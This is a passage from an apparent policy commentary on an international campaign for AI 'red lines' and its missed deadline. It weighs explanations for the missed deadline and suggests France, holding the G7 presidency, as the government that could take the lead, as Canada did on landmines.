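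Publishing a draft would help tell these explanations apart. If friendly governments sent it back because they couldn't agree on what it prohibited, the critics who call red lines premature would have a strong case. If those governments signed and the United States, China or Russia refused, obstruction would be the better explanation. If nobody replied, it would be hard to argue that the campaign had achieved more than publicity.

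The most likely explanation for now is that the deadline was never realistic and no government cared enough to take the lead. Canada took the lead on landmines when its foreign minister surprised even his allies by setting a date to sign a treaty that didn't exist yet. France was the obvious candidate to do the same for AI this year because it holds the G7 presidency, which ends on the same day as the campaign's deadline.
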